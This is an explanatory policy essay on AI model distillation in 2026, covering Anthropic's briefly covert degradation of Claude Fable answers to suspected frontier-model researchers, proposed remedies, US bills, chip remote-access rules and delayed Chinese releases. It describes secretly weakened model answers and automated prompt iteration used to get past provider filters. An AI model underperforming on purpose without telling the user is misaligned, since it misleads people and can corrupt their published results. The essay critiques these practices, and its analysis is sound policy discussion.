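Research can also look like harvesting because of its volume, since a single benchmark can take tens of thousands of automated requests. Anthropic acknowledges that harmless machine learning work can trigger its filter for competing models. A commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay by a safety researcher, reported that Anthropic's system moved them from Fable 5 to the weaker Opus 4.8 while they were checking the mathematics in a published paper. This documented mistake did little damage, since the commenter still thought the work was good and would not have noticed the switch without the notice.

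Fear of such mistakes had a larger effect. The essay describes friends in safety research who were extremely hesitant to use Fable at all because they couldn't tell whether their work would trigger Anthropic's restrictions.

### Answers made worse in secret

That uncertainty arose because Anthropic had originally made the restrictions invisible. When it released Fable 5 on 9 June, it disclosed on one page of the model's 319-page system card, a safety document, that it would make Claude less effective for people working on frontier language models. (Moonshot's Randy Xian dated Fable's public release three weeks later. The 9 June date would have given Moonshot about five weeks to copy it, rather than 15 days.) Claude would still answer, but Anthropic would weaken the answer without the user knowing, by changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activity or making small adjustments to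 its parameters.

The policy targeted people asking for help building models, rather than people collecting answers to train on. But like the altered replies that US agencies later recommended for suspected distillers, it meant that a wrongly suspected user would get worse work without knowing it. Suppose a researcher asks Claude to program two training methods so she can compare them. If Claude does a poor job on the second, she may conclude that the first is better and publish a false result. If Claude refused instead, she would lose a few minutes and use another model. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* notes that researchers also worried they had paid for the weakened answers.

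Anthropic estimated that the restrictions would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It reversed the policy within about a day, keeping the restrictions but making them visible. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who apologised and said the company had "made the wrong tradeoff".

Anthropic had serious reasons for originally making the blocks invisible. A visible block tells an attacker that an attempt has failed, so software can keep changing a prompt until one gets through. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, mentions that the UK's AI Security Institute had recently published a method of this kind that worked against Anthropic's filters. Willison also quotes Anthropic's explanation that it can target invisible safeguards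 more narrowly, with very few false positives, while visible ones have to withstand probing. Making the blocks visible therefore probably meant blocking more users, and Anthropic warned Fortune to expect more false positives while it refined the filters.

Even so, the case for telling users when a restriction applies is stronger. Ten visible mistakes may do less harm than one hidden mistake, because people can work around or report a refusal they know about. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes how the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model in Fable's first days, and how Fable soon answered it normally. That mistake came from a biology filter, but nobody could have reported it if the filter had been hidden. A provider could also widen a hidden restriction without customers noticing.

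Secrecy may also work better on honest users than on distillers. The NSA, CISA and FBI say distillers already check replies for tampering. A distiller with thousands of accounts can send the same question from several of them and compare the answers, which a researcher with one account cannot do. Another commenter on the essay doubted that distillers would easily spot the tampering, because someone who has never seen Fable's best work on AI research may not recognise a weakened version. That objection is fair if every account gets the weakened answer, but less so if the provider alters only the replies to accounts it suspects.

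Hidden alteration is easier to defend when the provider has tied hundreds of accounts to one distiller than when a single account has sent some unusual prompts, because a mistake is less likely. A provider could also tell customers a few weeks later that it had altered their answers, and refund them. By then a distiller would have wasted its time, but a researcher might already have used the altered answers.

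### Ways to share the burden

Anthropic already gives a reason when one of its filters blocks a request, and tells customers to contact support with the request's ID if rewording it doesn't help. Customers can appeal some blocks this way, but the process is slow for software that runs overnight. A company accused of distillation needs more, including enough time to examine its records and a person at the provider who will read them.

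Refunding honest customers would be cheap. In the worked example, with 10,000 tokens per request and an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, refunding all 100,000 wrongly blocked requests would cost $10,000 a day. But it is difficult to work out who deserves a refund, and refunding every blocked request would also return $270,000 a day to distillers at their peak. Giving each account 100 free refusals a month would allow a distiller with 3,500 accounts 350,000 free attempts a month. Refunds after a successful appeal would be safer. A provider could also automatically refund verified customers with a long record of ordinary use, as long as it watched for stolen keys.

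Researchers could apply for verified access. Anthropic has a scheme like this for cybersecurity, in which applicants state what security controls they have. A similar scheme for reasoning traces could require researchers to store the traces securely and promise not to train on them. Anthropic has found that distillers exploit educational accounts and security research programmes, so it would have good reason to check applicants carefully. But careful checks favour universities over independent researchers and let Anthropic choose who may study its models. An outside body could approve applicants instead.

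Volume limits would spare small users but do little against networks of accounts. R1's 800,000 fine-tuning examples, spread over 3,500 accounts, would come to about 230 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer can exceed in a day. A limit low enough to stop the distiller would also stop the programmer. A limit would work better if the provider applied it to all of a verified organisation's accounts together.

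Providers could also narrow their bans. In its February memo, quoted by The Deep View, OpenAI wrote that customers may not use its outputs to create "imitation frontier AI models that replicate our capabilities". That is much narrower than the ban on competing models in its terms, and plainly would not cover a student's small model. CNAS (2026) notes that OpenAI also offers business customers tools for authorised distillation. By contrast, the ban on competing products in Anthropic's consumer terms covers using Claude "to develop or train any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models". A narrower rule would give a wrongly blocked researcher clear grounds for appeal, though filters would still make mistakes because they check only the prompts, not the size of the model being built. The rule would matter more if Congress passed H.R. 8283, which relies on providers' terms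 and has no separate exemption for research.

Of these options, narrower bans and refunds on appeal seem the easiest to adopt, because they give distillers hardly any new opportunities. Verified access would help researchers most but take longer to set up.

All of these remedies depend on how much a provider will reveal about its suspicions. Labs have good reasons to keep their detection signals and logs secret, but a provider can help an accused customer without revealing either. It could name the API key involved, the dates and the approximate number of requests. A distiller already knows what it sent, so it would learn little beyond which of its keys had been caught, and it would learn that from a ban anyway. An honest company could use the same details to find the test program or stolen key that caused the problem.

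## October to December 2026: chip rules, new bills and delayed Chinese releases

In the three months after the September advisory, the US government does not appear to have punished any company for distillation. Members of Congress proposed federal guidance on the subject and recommended penalties. The strongest new measure was a Commerce Department chip rule, which since 19 November has restricted how much American computing power Chinese companies can rent in overseas data centres, whether or not they have copied anyone's model.

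### A bill for federal guidance

The AI Cyber Defense Act would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks by entities from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. Johnson reported on 22 October that Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, sponsored the bill. Unlike H.R. 8283, which would expose foreign distillers to sanctions, this bill would mainly give American companies advice.

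NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that open-model developers rely on. Each obvious definition has a problem. If NIST counted every breach of a provider's terms, providers would in effect write the definition. If it required fake accounts, it would miss a lab that bought transcripts of Claude conversations from a data vendor. If it required an intention to train a rival model, providers could seldom apply the definition, because they can't tell from their logs how the answers are used. A good standard could still help honest customers, for example by specifying how providers should measure false positives and how much notice they should give before closing an account.

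Harrigan's case for the bill is that China may be choosing to stay behind. He thinks Chinese companies can follow six to 12 months behind American ones for "5 to 10% of the spend", wait until the American market falters, and then use the money they saved to overtake. Following does cost less than leading, so the incentive exists. But his figures imply that followers spend ten to 20 times less, while Epoch AI tentatively estimated that distillation cuts the computing a lab needs several-fold, probably not tenfold. Chinese labs also spend less involuntarily, because they can't buy enough advanced chips. And a company can't overtake the leader by copying it, so it would need its own research teams and computing power well before the American market faltered.

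### Chinese labs and the Entity List

A tougher option is to put the accused labs on the Entity List, which would restrict exports to them. Hansen argues that doing so, along with passing H.R. 8283, would buy the United States time to develop its own models safely. Besides putting a distiller's accounts at risk, a listing would threaten its supply of American goods and could scare off business partners that have nothing to do with AI models.

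Two of the labs that Anthropic accused in September were already on the Entity List for other reasons. The Commerce Department added SenseTime in October 2019 over surveillance in Xinjiang, and Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. Zhipu's record since then is discouraging for supporters of listing. It made over 3.4 million exchanges with Claude in 17 days about a year and a half later, by Anthropic's count. The House Homeland Security Committee also reports that an American AI company tested Zhipu's newest model in September and found that it could build complete cyber exploits by itself, about as well as Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview could five months earlier.

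Zhipu might have progressed even faster without the listing. But a listing restricts exports and doesn't stop anyone from opening accounts under false names. It also adds little to the controls on advanced chips, because American rules already require a licence to send them to any company headquartered in China.

The controls are also weak on subsidiaries. In September 2025 the department issued a rule extending them to affiliates of certain listed companies, then suspended it that November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the rule suspended until 10 January 2027. Until then, if the department listed Moonshot in Beijing, it would normally have to list a Moonshot subsidiary in Singapore separately for the controls to cover it.

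The department did add seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand in late November. They included the data centre company Megaspeed, as Revell reported in *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (2026), and Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore firm that ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) describes as an Alibaba subsidiary. According to the listing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), officials saw a "significant risk" that the companies would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users. The listing does not state that any diversion occurred. Anthropic attributes its largest distillation campaign to Alibaba, but the department did not give copying as its reason for adding the companies.

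Alibaba has been on a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies since June. ABC News' *Pentagon adds tech giant Alibaba, electric car maker BYD* (2026) says the list bars companies from American defence contracts. This list is separate from the Entity List.

Going further could lead China to retaliate, as its commerce ministry had already threatened to do in July, according to AsiaOne's *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes* (2026).

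### The House chairmen's report

On 20 November John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairmen of the House committees on China and homeland security, published the results of a seven-month investigation. Its scope included unauthorised distillation, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), but the chairmen concentrated on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. They questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which built its Composer 2 coding model on Moonshot's Kimi.

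IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives details for two of these companies, Airbnb and DoorDash. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and it estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything.

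That last fact limits what sanctions could achieve. If the government barred Americans from dealing with Alibaba, Airbnb might have to rebuild its assistant, but Alibaba would lose no revenue from Airbnb. This may change, because the chairmen report that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

The chairmen compared Chinese models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers kept buying that equipment after Congress's first warnings, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. A company can replace software without visiting thousands of radio towers, but the chairmen think models are harder to trace because anyone can download, adapt and rename them.

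Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, counted 12 recommendations, including an American open-weight initiative and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Another is an "AI bill of materials", a list of the components behind an AI product, which could have revealed Composer 2's origin before outside developers noticed it. These measures would apply to a Chinese model whether or not its developer had copied anything. The recommendations on penalizing illicit extraction take up about one of the roughly twelve pages of the chairmen's proposals.

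The evidence on copying is also partly second-hand. The chairmen cite the September advisory, which repeats some of Anthropic's claims, and they consulted American AI developers. They also received classified briefings, so they may know more than they published. They found that American companies were helping to supply training data for Chinese models. Some of a Chinese model's abilities could therefore come from those suppliers, without anyone harvesting Claude's answers.

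### What the November rule covers

American rules already restricted sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, but a Chinese lab could rent the same chips from a foreign data centre. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted these rentals in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November.

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they have "knowledge" that the data centre will give certain companies direct or indirect access to a significant amount of computing power. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Officials will decide applications case by case. Exporters and data centres must also investigate who owns their customers.

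Suppose a data centre in Osaka buys 2,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to serve a German bank. The exporter needs no licence under this part of the rule. If the bank leaves a year later, the operator needs a licence to rent all the chips to Moonshot, even though it bought them lawfully. It would also need one if the new customer were a Singapore company with a parent in Beijing. It would not need one if a Chinese online shop wanted the chips only to recommend products, because the rule exempts commercial recommender systems.

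Data centres that were already serving such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue serving them. The department is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January.

The threshold for a "significant" amount is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so

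989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) similarly puts the threshold at about 750 H100s. The rule adds up the computing power of data centres that work as one system, so operators can't avoid the threshold by splitting chips among several buildings.

DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 H800 chips, nearly three times the threshold. H800s calculate as fast as H100s but exchange data more slowly. It reported using 512 H800s, which is below the threshold, for the main training that then turned V3 into R1. A lab could therefore still rent enough chips for the kind of fine-tuning in which harvested answers are most useful, at least for a model of V3's size. Kimi K3 has about four times as many parameters as V3 and would need more chips or more time.

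Another part of the rule affects people with no connection to China. It requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of diversion. Senders that meet reporting requirements don't need a licence if the recipient is headquartered in the United States or has an American parent. A Brazilian start-up may therefore have to wait for a licence to receive chips that an American competitor in São Paulo can get without one. On 26 November The News International reported that Nvidia had halted server shipments to the four Asian countries.

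### How it differs from a rule on distillation

The computing rule applies to the chips a company uses, while a distillation rule would apply to the source of its training data. In the first three rows of the table, the lab is Chinese and nobody gave permission for the harvesting.

| Case | Does the computing rule require a licence? | Is it unauthorised distillation? |
|---|---|---|
| A lab trains on its own data, using 2,000 H100s it rents in Japan | Yes | No |
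| A lab harvests two million of Claude's answers and trains on Huawei chips in Hangzhou | No | Yes |
| A lab harvests the same answers and trains on 300 H100s it rents in Japan | No, the amount is below the threshold | Yes |
| An American lab harvests two million answers from a rival's model | No | Yes |

The computing rule is also easier to enforce. Officials have to establish who owns a customer and how much computing power it rents. Shell companies can hide ownership, but officials can check a data centre's contracts and count its chips. To enforce a distillation rule, they would have to prove who sent millions of prompts through resellers and what those senders did with the replies.

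The Commerce Department did not present the rule as a response to copying, and its summary doesn't mention distillation. In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) called the rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), Moolenaar praised it for closing loopholes that China had exploited "for years".

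The department also disclosed that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never seen this happen with a Bureau of Industry and Security rule before (Stan, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, 2026).

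### Whether chip controls limit copying or encourage it

In February, Anthropic had argued that copying makes chip controls look less effective than they are. If, hypothetically, the controls alone would leave a Chinese lab 12 months behind but harvested answers reduced the gap to seven, an observer who didn't know about the harvesting would underestimate the effect of the controls by five months and might decide they weren't worth keeping. Anthropic added that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, so chip controls also limit copying.

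The first argument is logically sound, but its importance depends on how many months copying saves, which outsiders can't measure. Without that number, the argument can fit almost any result. Its supporters can say that copying is hiding the effect of the controls if the gap shrinks, or that the controls are working if the gap grows.

The second argument is only partly right. Claude's answers come from computers that serve Anthropic's customers, so a lab needs little computing power of its own to collect them. It does need chips to train on the answers, but R1's final stages took a modest number. Anthropic's point is stronger for a model as large as Kimi K3, and for reinforcement learning, in which the student model makes many attempts at each problem. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in controls that hold back its competitors, although this doesn't make its reasoning wrong.

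Critics of the controls, by contrast, argue that the same shortage encourages copying. A lab with plenty of chips can have its own model attempt each problem 16 times and keep the correct answers. If it loses half of those chips, it has more reason to take finished answers from Claude, which are produced on someone else's chips. On this view, every new restriction makes harvested answers more valuable, and the November rule did so just as American labs were trying to stop the harvesting.

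A shortage of chips can't be the only motive, however. Musk testified that xAI had partly distilled OpenAI's models, and xAI could buy Nvidia's best chips. The two sides may also be describing different degrees of shortage. A lab that harvests another model's answers needs less computing power to create training data, but it still needs computing power to train on that data. A mild shortage could therefore increase copying, while a severe one would leave the lab unable to use much of what it had copied.

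Another objection is that cutting China off speeds up its self-reliance. While Chinese labs can rent Nvidia's chips and learn from Claude, Chinese chipmakers and data companies struggle to win their business. Once the labs lose access to both, they have to buy from Chinese suppliers, which gain the revenue and experience to improve. The United States would then lose its leverage as well as its sales. It would also lose a source of information, since Anthropic could describe SenseTime's distillation software only because SenseTime had used Claude to write it.

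This objection is more convincing for data than for chips. Some analysts expect China's industry for expert-written training data to grow quickly if the labs need it. Building factories that can match Nvidia's suppliers takes many years, and China was already trying before the dispute over distillation began. Even if the November rule increases demand for Chinese chips, it could first leave Chinese labs short of computing power for several model generations.

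### The first reported delays

On 26 November, Reuters reported that the new restrictions were slowing Chinese labs. The Business Times carried the story as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but had not done so. The last row of the table comes from The News International's own account, published the same day.

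| Lab | Reported effect | Reported cause | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.AI | GLM-5.5 misses its planned November release | Partly the safeguards against distillation | Yes |
| Z.AI | The release slips to early 2027 or later | The computing rule | Not yet |
| Moonshot | The usual six months between major releases becomes 12 or more | Complete loss of overseas computing | Not yet |
| DeepSeek | Its lag behind the best American models grows from between three and six months to nine | Complete loss of answers to distil | Not yet |

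Only the first effect had occurred. Two anonymous people familiar with the matter told Reuters about the missed date, but only one blamed the safeguards, and only in part. Z.AI did not immediately comment. People inside a Chinese company might exaggerate the harm to discredit American restrictions, or to excuse a delay that had other causes.

GLM-5.5's size may instead explain the missed November date. The model has roughly 3 trillion parameters, about four times as many as the one Z.AI was already using, and training a much larger model often causes delays. The computing rule is a less likely cause, because it had been in force for only a week and gave existing suppliers 90 days. It could still have affected Z.AI's plans if data centre operators became cautious early.

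The delay, which the safeguards may have caused, was also short when Reuters reported it. Z.AI still hoped to finish training and release GLM-5.5 by the end of 2026, but the computing rule later made that doubtful. If the release slips well into 2027, it will be very hard to tell how much of the delay came from the safeguards and how much came from losing chips.

Z.AI still released GLM-5.4, an update of an older 750-billion-parameter model, on 23 November. The company says design changes let it perform as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If that is true, Z.AI can make real progress without the delayed model or many more chips. It may also have released GLM-5.4 as a stopgap because its flagship wasn't ready.

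Moonshot's forecast concerns computing power, so it doesn't show that the company depends on copying. It also assumes that Moonshot loses all its overseas access, though the rule allows smaller rentals and lets larger suppliers apply for licences. The News International reported that Moonshot had recently cancelled a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, which is better evidence that the company expects trouble. At the late-November market price of $7.19 an hour for a B300, a Blackwell chip, $150 million would rent about 2,400 chips for a year, far more than the threshold allows without a licence. The price had fallen 7% since the end of October, which would fit a loss of Chinese customers, but rental prices change for many reasons.

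The estimate attributed to DeepSeek's researchers is the most interesting because it concerns distillation alone. It implies that answers from other companies' models save DeepSeek three to six months. That would be a substantial benefit, but would also mean that DeepSeek could stay within a year of the leaders without those answers. If the estimate is genuine, it suggests that DeepSeek's own researchers think the company relies on distillation to some extent. But The News International names no source for the estimate and doesn't explain how the researchers calculated it. They could not have observed a complete loss of access, since some harvesting probably continued.

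Moonshot's next major release may offer an early check on the forecast. Counting from Kimi K3 in July, its usual schedule would bring a successor in mid-January 2027, about a month before existing data centres need their licences. A release on that date would be weak evidence about the rule's effect, because Moonshot may have done most of the training on chips it can still rent.
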